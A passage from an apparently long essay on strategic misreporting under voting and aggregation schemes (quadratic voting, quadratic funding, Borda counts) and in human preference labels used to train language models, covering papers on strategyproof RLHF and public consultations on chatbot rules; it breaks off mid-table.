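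Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, measured behaviour more directly by giving a representative sample of Americans opportunities to donate to a campaign group or write to a senator. Quadratic votes predicted these actions better than a Likert scale did. Asking people how important each issue was to them also improved on the scale, though less consistently. These surveys suggest that a budget makes people think about what matters most to them, but they don't test whether people would vote honestly when doing so might make them lose a decision.

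Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, came closer to a real vote. They recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to vote on four proposals for the state's 2016 ballot, promising $250 to an organisation that supported any proposal that passed. Half the participants got one bonus vote. The others used a simplified quadratic scheme in which they could cast four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. To measure intensity, they also asked everyone to divide 100 points among the proposals.

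Both schemes led to the same four results as majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez resampled each group 10,000 times and simulated several ways people might use their votes.

| | Bonus vote | Quadratic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible welfare gain under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
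| Share of possible welfare gain under the scheme | 85% | 98% |

The gains are measured against random decisions. Neither improvement over majority voting was statistically significant. In simulations using participants' actual votes, welfare fell in 28% of minority victories under the bonus vote and 36% under the quadratic scheme. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic scheme, 40% cast a single vote of the heaviest kind, although in theory only 24% should have. The welfare measure also gave everyone 100 points, so it couldn't show whether some people cared more about all four proposals than others did.

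*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) had reported better results for the bonus vote, using other survey data. Minorities with particularly intense preferences won at least one contest with a probability of 15–30%, and these victories raised total welfare 85–95% of the time.

In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank more than 100 bills that needed funding. Each member had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes. This showed that legislators could use the method, but not whether they reported their preferences honestly, because nobody knew what their true preferences were.

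In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias describe a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, that included a comparison group. They gave city councillors summaries of residents' views from either a quadratic or a Likert survey, then compared the councillors' votes on ten items with the residents' preferences. Councillors tended to give more support to items that residents supported more strongly, but the relationship was almost the same for both surveys, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.71. The sample was small, and party loyalty may have limited the effect of any survey.

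### False identities and traded votes

Under quadratic pricing, each additional vote from an account costs more than the last, so people can get more votes for the same credits by using several accounts. With 100 credits, one account can buy 10 votes on an issue. If its owner divides the credits equally among four accounts, each can buy 5 votes, for a total of 20.

| Accounts | Votes if they share 100 credits | Votes if each gets its own 100 credits |
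|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

When 100 accounts share the credits, each vote costs one credit, so the price no longer rises with the number of votes. Under storable votes, people gain nothing by dividing a fixed stock among several accounts. But when votes have a constant price and an equal chance of mattering on every issue, people do best to put them all on the issue they care about most. A rising price encourages people to spread their votes across issues, but also to divide their credits among several accounts.

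Real people can also get more votes from the same credits by trading votes. Suppose Ann cares only about issue 1 and Bo only about issue 2. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both issues, each person buys about 7.07 votes per issue, and each issue gets about 14.1. A hundred people who each care about a different issue could raise the votes on every one of those issues from 10 to 100 by each spending one credit on every issue. Their ballots would then look as if they all cared equally about every issue.

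*Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argues that collusion is a bigger problem under quadratic voting than under ordinary voting. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, uses approximate calculations to study the damage. The later paper on fixed budgets says his results show that the method is somewhat robust to certain forms of collusion and fraud. A secret ballot helps because Ann can't check whether Bo voted as he promised. But the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *quadratic voting and collusion*, points out that the ballot must be so private that voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to. Otherwise, someone could buy their votes and the system would become "one-dollar-one-vote".

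The same problem affects quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 as a way to finance public goods. People donate to projects, and a sponsor tops up the donations so that each project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where the c's are the individual donations. An extra dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by the sum of all the square roots divided by √cᵢ. Donors stop giving when this increase is worth exactly a dollar to them. At that point, the last dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ divided by the sum of the roots to donor i, and these shares add up to 1. The project therefore grows until another dollar of funding is worth exactly a dollar to all the donors together, provided they ignore the cost of the sponsor's money.

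If one person donates $100, the project receives $100 and the sponsor adds nothing. If 100 people donate $1 each, it receives 100² = $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Someone who wants to fund their own project can therefore turn $100 into $10,000 by donating $1 from each of 100 fake accounts. In practice the sponsor has a fixed pot and scales all the top-ups down, so the fake accounts reduce what honest projects receive.

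Gitcoin, a platform that began using quadratic funding in 2019, mainly for open-source software, has channelled more than $50 million to projects. It attracted both false accounts and coordinated donations. In 2022 it began scoring donors on evidence that they are distinct people, and it has also used formulas that reduce the top-up when the same donors repeatedly support the same projects. These measures make cheating harder, but they can also penalise honest donors who lack the right credentials or belong to a close-knit community. Gitcoin's record shows that quadratic funding can operate on a large scale, but only with continual checks on donors' identities, because the basic formula assumes that each donor is a distinct person.

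### Dominant issues and control of the agenda

A budget also works badly when one issue matters far more than the rest. Suppose Rosa still has 49 credits and values her first three issues at 6, 3 and 2 points, but a fourth issue is worth 24 to her. Her best votes are now about 6.7 on the new issue and 1.7, 0.8 and 0.6 on the others. A neighbour on the other side who values the new issue at only 6 and cares about nothing else can cast 7 votes on it and outvote her. If everyone cares almost only about the same issue, they each cast about 7 votes on it, and the result is the same as under majority rule.

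Whoever controls the list of issues can exploit this. The fourth issue cuts Rosa's votes on her 6-point issue from 6 to 1.7. An opponent could therefore propose something Rosa hates, even if it is unlikely to pass, just to make her spend credits on stopping it. If she saves her credits instead, the proposal might pass.

Control over the order alone seems less dangerous if everyone knows the full list in advance. Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studied committees in which each member had one bonus vote and the chair decided the order of the proposals. There is always an equilibrium in which all members use the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most, whatever the order, so the chair cannot count on making the others use up their bonus votes before her favourite proposal comes up. She can do slightly better if the order reveals where she will use her own bonus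 vote, because the others then avoid competing with her there. The effects on welfare were very small in Casella's calculations, and in her experiments the chair's control made almost no difference to payoffs.

Order can matter more when members trade favours. Fischbacher and Schudy (*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*) found that members of laboratory committees voting on a known series of proposals formed vote-trading coalitions that favoured early proposals, even when chairs arranged the order to their own advantage. The other members did little to punish the chairs, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members.

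## Exaggeration in the feedback that trains language models

A labeler who compares two outputs can exaggerate her preference even though she only picks one output or the other, without giving a number. The Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, and a labeler can control how consistent she is.

Suppose a labeler compares many pairs of answers, one brief and one detailed. She slightly prefers brief answers, and the formula predicts that she will pick them 60% of the time. If she picks them with frequency p, the formula gives an estimated gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the two scores.

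| How often she picks the brief answer | Inferred gap | Compared with the gap at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 7.3 times |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 17 times |

By picking the brief answer 95% of the time, the rater makes her preference look about seven times as strong as it is. She only has to pick the other kind of answer less often, without misstating which kind she prefers.

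Labelers may exaggerate without being dishonest. Developers ask them to pick the better output, and a labeler who always notices a slight difference will always make the same choice. The formula that infers the strength of preferences from these choices can't distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless person with a strong one.

How much a labeler can gain depends on how the developer combines the labels. Suppose seven labelers prefer output A and three prefer output B, all with the mild preference described above. One developer pools their labels and fits a single reward model. Another estimates each labeler's gap separately and adds up the results.

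| | A's share of the pooled labels | A's lead when the gaps are added |
|---|---|---|
| All ten pick their preferred output 60% of the time | 54% | 1.6 |
| One supporter of B picks it 95% of the time | 50.5% | −0.9 |
| All three supporters of B pick it 95% of the time | 43.5% | −6.0 |
| All ten pick their preferred output 95% of the time | 68% | 11.8 |

Labelers can gain by exaggerating whether the developer pools their choices or adds up separate estimates of their utilities. Pooling limits the effect, because a labeler can do no more than pick B every time. With separate estimates, a labeler who picks B 99.9% of the time can outweigh 17 honest supporters of A.

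### Pooled labels and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes pooled training when labelers disagree. If data is unlimited, pairs are drawn at random from all possible pairs, and the reward model can fit any pattern of scores, then the model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which here means the average chance that a labeler prefers an output to another one. This happens because, at the best fit, each output's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, and outputs with higher scores have higher predicted shares.

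The Borda count depends on how many other outputs a labeler ranks below a given one, not on how strongly she prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer other content by 1 point, and the remaining 20 value the information at 20 points. Mentioning the grant would raise total welfare by 320 points, but the labels would be four to one against it.

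More comparisons wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank outputs correctly by average utility. Pooled training does rank them correctly when disagreement resembles random noise with the same distribution for every output. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers can end up using this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral on how to combine people's preferences.

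As in elections, the Borda count can reward people for misstating their order of preference. Suppose five labelers each compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C, once and always pick the one they prefer. Three labelers rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last. Each answer appears in ten comparisons.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
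| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Two supporters of A pick C over B | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, B gets the top score, even though three of the five labelers prefer A. A's supporters already pick it every time, so they can't give it more wins. But they can take wins from B by picking C over it, and if two of them do this, A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues infer this incentive from existing theory about the Borda count and don't report any labelers acting on it.

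Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, which helps developers notice disagreement. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the outputs explained 0.53 of the variation in scores, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. A low share can be a sign that labelers are applying different standards, but the method doesn't change what labelers gain by misreporting.

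### Overstating a feature that nobody cares about

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats labelers as players in a game. Each output has a list of known features, and a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each of k labelers receives a fixed set of n comparisons. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights, while a strategic labeler can choose as if she had any other weights. Labelers care about what the final model produces, and the developer wants to maximise their average utility.

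Two existing methods estimate each labeler's preferences separately. One maximises a cautious estimate of total utility, and the other maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. Neither is strategyproof. For example, suppose a developer uses the first method, and one labeler values only accuracy while another values only humour. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no humour. A's total utility is 1 and B's is ¾, so A is better. But if the first labeler's choices suggest that she dislikes humour as much as she likes accuracy, her estimated utility from A is 0. A's apparent total falls to ½, so the developer chooses B. Her actual utility rises from ½ to ¾, while the other labeler's falls from ½ to 0.

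A labeler can do far more damage by overstating how much she values a feature that no one else cares about. Suppose ten labelers each put a weight of 0.3 on accuracy. An eleventh, Nora, cares only about mentions of her home town and puts a weight of 1 on them.

| | Accuracy | Mentions of the town | Bullet points | True total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

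Nora can make B win by exaggerating how much she likes bullet points, because B consists entirely of them. If she picks the output with bullet points 96% of the time whenever only one of the two has them, the developer will estimate her weight on bullet points at about 3.2. B then seems to be worth 3.2 points and beats A. Nora gains 0.1 points and the others lose 3 between them. She can do this without comparing A with B, because the developer applies the weights from her other comparisons to both answers. Exaggerating her love of the town wouldn't help her much, because B barely mentions it, and even a weight of 5 would add only 0.5 points to B's total.

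Shortening B's mention of the town can make Nora's gain arbitrarily small compared with the others' loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic labeler can destroy almost all of the possible welfare. In their proof, the other labelers' preferences are so weak that together they only equal the maximum weight the developer allows for one person. Lowering this maximum would weaken the attack but also hide preferences that really are strong.

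### The cost of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method without payments achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats training as an election with one prompt, where each possible answer has its own feature. Each labeler values her favourite answer at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1 and all other answers at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule, if it doesn't use chance, must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between only two answers.

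Suppose the method follows one labeler out of k. Her favourite answer is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. Her favourite has a total utility of about 1, while her second choice would have almost k. If the method instead considers only two answers, every labeler may place almost no value on either.

Choosing at random doesn't help when there are far more possible answers than labelers. Each of k labelers may then have a different favourite while all share the same second choice, as in Dutta and colleagues' example of 1,000 voters. In that case, using the favourite of a randomly drawn labeler achieves only about 1/k of the best total. This argument doesn't work with only three possible answers, but a language model can write a practically unlimited number.

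### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kinds of choice a developer faces. Their method extends the median rule to many features at once. The MLEs in its name are maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make a labeler's recorded choices most probable. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately.
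2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind that labeler's choices.
3. Find every set of medians that could result from picking one point in each labeler's region and taking the median weight on each feature.
4. Rate each candidate model by the set of medians that makes it look worst, and choose the model with the best rating.

The main assumption is that the developer can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best model is as funny as possible if the median weight on humour is positive, and as serious as possible if it is negative. Since only the sign of the median matters, the method would be strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights exactly, for much the same reason that the median rule is strategyproof for a single quantity.

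Real labels give only noisy estimates. A labeler who slightly likes humour may happen to make choices that suggest a slight dislike, and she can reduce this risk by picking the funnier output more consistently than she honestly would. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, she can't gain more by misreporting than a constant times

κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features. The coverage factor κ is small if her comparisons give good information about all the features that a model could vary. If she labels four times as many pairs of the same kind, the limit falls by about half.

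In real answers, features are often linked. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as complete as possible. When features compete, a labeler may gain by misstating their preference about one to influence another. Puppe and Rollmann's normalized median has a similar weakness, because the shares of the three projects must add up to 100.

The gap between the method's welfare and the best possible welfare also has an upper bound, which has two parts. The first comes from using the median instead of the mean and is proportional to √(d × log(k/δ) / k), so it shrinks as the number of labelers, k, grows. The second comes from estimation error and increases with k, in proportion to k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing,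 so the developer needs about eight times as many labels in total.

The 2025 preprint's proof of the first part treats the median and the mean of many independently drawn weights as nearly equal. This is correct if the weights are spread symmetrically around their mean, but not in general. Suppose seven in every ten labelers put a weight of 1 on humour and the other three put a weight of −4 on it. Each unit of humour then changes welfare by 7 − 12 = −5 points per ten labelers. But the median weight is 1, so the method, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature, chooses as much humour as possible, however many labelers take part.

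### A separate vote on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask how to combine the weights that people report, leaving aside how to estimate preferences. In their model, the developer knows which queries the deployed model will face, and each query is a choice between two answers. They summarise a model by its impact, which lists how much more of each feature the model delivers on average than a coin toss on every query would. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the weight she gives that feature, so any given person is equally well off under two models with the same impact.

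The developer can then hold a separate vote on each query. A person's weights show which of the two answers she prefers, and doubling all of them doesn't change her votes. Nobody gains by voting for the answer she likes less, because an extra vote for an answer never lowers its chance of being the model's reply, and a vote on one query doesn't affect any other query.

Many voting rules fit this description. If 70 of 100 people prefer the first answer, majority rule always gives that answer. Another rule, called random dictatorship, gives it 70% of the time, which is the same as picking one person at random for each query and following her choice.

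Running a separate model for each person would be expensive. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as a random-dictatorship lottery. Its answer probabilities on individual queries may differ from the lottery's, as long as the averages over all queries match. If the lottery would always give particular answers, for instance because everyone agrees on them, a single model can come as close as the developer likes, but matching the lottery exactly would require infinitely large weights.

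Random dictatorship can't guarantee any share of the best possible welfare when utilities aren't rescaled. Suppose 99 people prefer one answer by 1 point, and one person prefers the other by 100 points. Always giving the second answer is better than tossing a coin by ½ × (100 − 99) = 0.5 points. Random dictatorship gives the first answer 99% of the time, which is 0.49 points worse than tossing a coin. Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit of 1/k is milder because their proof assumes everyone values their favourite answer at 1, whereas here one person can have far more at stake than everyone else.

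Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared several methods using choices that 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset made between chatbot replies. They described the replies by 15 features and estimated each person's weights from her choices. Welfare varied widely from person to person under the utilitarian optimum, pooled training and random dictatorship, and each of these methods left some people worse off than coin tosses would. When the researchers assumed that people nearly always pick the reply they prefer, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the other methods.

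The developer can prevent such harm by requiring a minimum level of welfare for every person. In the Community Alignment data, stricter minimums lowered average welfare more, mainly because of a few people whose interests conflicted with everyone else's. Such minimums may bring back the incentive to misreport, since the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The calculations treated all recorded choices as honest, so they measure how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof method but not how much lying it would prevent.

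### When pooled training rewards honesty

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that standard pooled training can have the same effect as explicit votes. If each query is as common in training as in deployment, the trained model has the same impact as a procedure that draws a random labeler for each query and copies her label. This procedure is strategyproof if labelers always pick the output they prefer.

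This seems to conflict with the other two papers because they make different assumptions. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result requires deterministic labels. If an honest labeler picks A only 60% of the time, she can gain by picking it more often. Once she picks it every time, she has nothing more to gain, and each labeler effectively has one vote per query.

The result also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. In the example with answers A, B and C, two of A's supporters put A in first place by picking C over B. This helps them if the deployed model always gives the top-scoring answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume instead that the model keeps facing the same pairs and that each answer wins as often overall as it did in the labels. A then wins six comparisons out of ten with or without the lie, which only moves two wins from B to C. This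 leaves the liars worse off, because they like B more than C. The harder a developer trains the model to produce high-scoring outputs, the closer deployment comes to always giving the top answer, and the less such lies are deterred.

If the training comparisons differ from the queries in deployment, labelers can again influence important comparisons through their answers on unimportant ones, much as Nora does with her labels about bullet points.

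In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples of manipulation, methods estimate each labeler's weights and then add or compare the results. A labeler can then gain by making her weights look larger, even if everyone always picks the output they prefer. Researchers have proposed collecting preferences from individuals or groups separately, partly because pooled training can neglect minorities. Separate estimates let a minority show that it cares strongly, but they also increase the gain from pretending to care strongly.

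### Giving accurate labelers more weight

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, try to secure honesty by adjusting each worker's influence over time. In one of their examples, a navigation service asks people which of two statements about traffic is correct and uses their answers to fine-tune a language model. Each worker reports a probability, and the service takes a weighted average. When road sensors later reveal the truth, the service multiplies each worker's weight by

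1 − α × (report − outcome)²,

where α is a small positive number and the outcome is 1 if the statement was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The workers want to have as much weight as possible over the long run.

Suppose a worker thinks the statement has a 60% chance of being correct. If she reports 60%, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 95%, it is 0.36. The expected error is always lowest when she reports what she believes, so exaggerating reduces her influence.

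A small change to the formula can remove this property. Hedge, a common method, instead multiplies the weight by e^(−η × squared error). If η is 1, a worker who believes 60% maximises her expected weight after one round by reporting about 68%, because the exponential reduces the extra penalty for large errors. Another common approach is to judge workers by how well they agree with the others, so they can gain weight by guessing the majority's answer.

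Hao and Duan prove that, with N workers and T rounds, their method's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3 × √(T × ln(N) / 2). They mention weekly updates as one possible schedule. The error in any round is at most 1, and with 50 workers the limit averages 0.58 per round over 52 weekly rounds and 0.04 over 10,000 rounds. The method may do much better than this worst case, but the proof guarantees little for the first few years of weekly updates.

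The bigger problem is that this approach needs a correct answer to check people's reports against, and developers can't measure the correct answer to a question like how a chatbot should discuss abortion. The approach also assumes that workers want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the scheme because people who want to influence a model care about its final behaviour, not just the intermediate estimate. Such a person could gain weight by answering checkable questions honestly, then use that weight to exaggerate on questions that nobody can check.

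Repeated training can also remove the incentive to exaggerate in other ways. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a process in which a company and the public take turns filtering a model's outputs, and each new model is trained on what remains. After enough rounds, the only outputs left are the ones the public likes best among the company's favourites. Neither side can gain by misreporting. As in a dictatorship, the company always gets its way. The analysis treats the public as a single person, so it doesn't cover members of the public exaggerating against one another.

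### Labelers' motives and knowledge

Most professional labelers probably have little reason to manipulate a model. Their job is to follow instructions, and their employers can monitor their work. People who use the model have a more direct interest in how it behaves, and some of them also provide labels. For example, OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two replies and asks which is better.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, worry that these users will be careless rather than strategic, since nobody pays them or obliges them to read both replies. In their model, a user picks a reply with probability

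½ + η × (p − ½),

where p is the share of people who prefer that reply and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 60% of people prefer a reply, a user with an attentiveness of ½ picks it 55% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula infers only about half the true gap. Carelessness therefore has the opposite effect to exaggeration.

Cai and Li suggest generating the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's replies more often, so the developer can estimate each user's attentiveness and discard labels from those who seem careless. But a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless too.

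How much a labeler needs to know to exaggerate depends on the method. Under pooled training, she can exaggerate by always picking the output she prefers. To benefit from picking C over B, she must guess which answers are competing for the top score. Nora needs to know which features the developer uses and roughly how much the others care about accuracy, which an ordinary labeler is unlikely to find out. A single labeler among thousands also has very little effect on a pooled reward model. An organised group could have a much larger effect, and its members could share what they learned about the method.

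There is little evidence that labelers actually misreport their preferences to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite research showing that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, lie about their background, experience or devices when answering screening questions. They do this to get better-paid tasks, so the research shows that some online workers misreport for money, but not that they try to influence a model. Hao and Duan's other example is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan attribute this bias to a wish for influence, but forecasters may also expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labelers might misreport to promote their own views, but document no case of it.

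### Labels without a stable preference

A labeler can exaggerate a true preference only if they have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't reflect a true preference. Decades of survey research show that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

They looked for signs of this in two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of these cases (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the pairs of scores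 were within 15 points, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given clearly different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. They classified 25 as having no underlying preference, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, 4 as probable misreadings and 1 as a real but unsettled view. They had selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to labels in general. Both datasets contain scores rather than choices between two outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

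Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the labelers' inconsistencies weren't simply due to inattention, because they also occurred among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Because errors of this kind lean in one direction, they don't cancel out when a developer collects more labels.

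If many labelers have no preference, fewer have a reason to exaggerate, but those who do have more influence. Suppose 90 of 100 labelers slightly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, while an organised group of 10 always picks B. A still gets 54% of the pooled labels. If the 90 have no preference and pick at random, A gets only 45%, so the group of 10 makes B win.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing labelers for consistency and excluding or discounting responses that seem to express no preference. For 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. But someone who always picks the same side will easily pass a consistency test, so a strict filter could keep the labelers who exaggerate and remove honest ones who waver because they care only a little.

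## Public consultations on how AI systems should behave

Besides collecting labels, developers have asked members of the public more directly how a model should behave. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They expect some people to answer strategically, because every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards doing so.

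In one example, three people honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first person can gain by exaggerating, as people can when groups average budget proposals. If she reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, while the median stays at 6. The main consultations so far have asked for votes, rankings or written opinions instead of relying on average ratings, so strategic answers take other forms.

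### Voting on rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements on a platform called Polis, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

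Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting records and gave each statement a score:

(share of group 1 that agreed) × (share of group 2 that agreed).

A statement therefore needed support in both groups. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in the list of principles that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. The organisers merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained an experimental model on them. On a standard test, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list.

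People can't exaggerate how strongly they agree with a statement on this kind of ballot, but they can still gain by voting dishonestly. Statements competed because there was only room for 95 ideas. Suppose two statements are close to getting the last place. Olga, who is in group 2, agrees with both but cares much more about the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give short answers" | 66 of 70 agree | 55 of 70 agree | 0.741 |
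| "Explain your reasoning" | 60 of 70 agree | 60 of 70 agree | 0.735 |
| "Give short answers", if Olga disagrees | 66 of 70 agree | 54 of 70 agree | 0.727 |

Olga gets the statement she prefers into the list by rejecting another one she agrees with. Her vote matters only for statements near the cut-off, so she should vote "agree" on a statement only if she values it more than the others near the cut-off. Passing lowers a statement's score as much as disagreeing does, because the formula counts only the share of voters who agree.

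Olga would have much less reason to do this if the organisers had announced a minimum score in advance and accepted every statement that reached it, because each statement would then get its own yes-or-no vote. She might still want a short list, because this kind of training repeatedly picks a principle from the list and uses each one less often when the list is longer. The organisers would also have to accept a list of unpredictable length.

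Participants could also submit several versions of the same demand. Suppose 82% of each group would agree with the demand, for an expected score of 0.67. If 70 randomly chosen people from each group vote on it, it has about a 15% chance of reaching 0.723 by luck. If five versions go to different voters, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 56%. The organisers merged similar statements by hand, so extra versions would not have taken up extra places. But merging the winners afterwards still leaves the demand with extra chances of winning, so organisers have to catch duplicates before people vote. This would be harder if a campaign used a language model to write hundreds of versions.

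### Switching opinion groups

The software groups people by their votes, so participants can try to change their group by voting differently.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 95 of 100 agree | 22 of 30 agree | 0.70 |
| Ten supporters move to group 2 | 85 of 90 agree | 32 of 40 agree | 0.76 |

The same 117 people support the statement in both rows, but the statement reaches the cut-off only in the second. To switch groups, the ten supporters could copy group 2's typical votes on other statements. They lose little by doing this if those statements are certain to succeed or fail. Moving also gives them more influence, because one vote changes the share by about 3 percentage points in a group of 30 and by 1 point in a group of 100.

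However, the supporters would find it hard to predict the result because the software draws the groups from everyone's votes. Organisers could prevent this strategy by fixing the groups beforehand, for example by region or age, but those groups might not reflect the disagreements that matter.

### Ranking replies for OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each one and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

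OpenAI focused on the largest disagreements and drafted changes in two ways. In one, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

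A participant who knew this could try to exaggerate a small disagreement. Suppose the Model Spec ranks four replies A, B, C, D, while Olga's honest ranking is B, A, C, D. If we measure agreement by the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, she agrees on five of the six pairs, or 83%. If she instead reports B, C, D, A, she agrees on only three pairs, or 50%, and OpenAI is more likely to notice the disagreement. As under the Borda count, she gains by ranking the main rival to her favourite last. But her answer also supports changes that would put A below C and D, which she doesn't want.

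Olga would also have to write an explanation that fits her false ranking. Even then, her strategy might fail, because OpenAI's reviewers could reject the change. Since reviewers can reject any change, honest participants can't be sure their answers will have any effect either. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants and so may have misread what they wanted.

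### Writing a joint statement with an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine uses language models to help a group write a statement that all its members can support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The questions were about British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age, but a developer could use the same method to consult people about AI.

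Participants, usually in groups of five, write their opinions in private. One model drafts 16 statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings to choose a statement. It repeats this process to produce a few statements, which the participants rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the winner, rank a set of revised statements, and choose between the first winner and the revised one. The researchers used the results to evaluate the system, not to set policy.

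The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which may be less open to exaggeration than summed utilities, according to the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. But people can still gain by misstating their order of preference. The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle among three statements, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority.

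| | Honest rankings | Strategic rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Y, X, Z | Y, Z, X |
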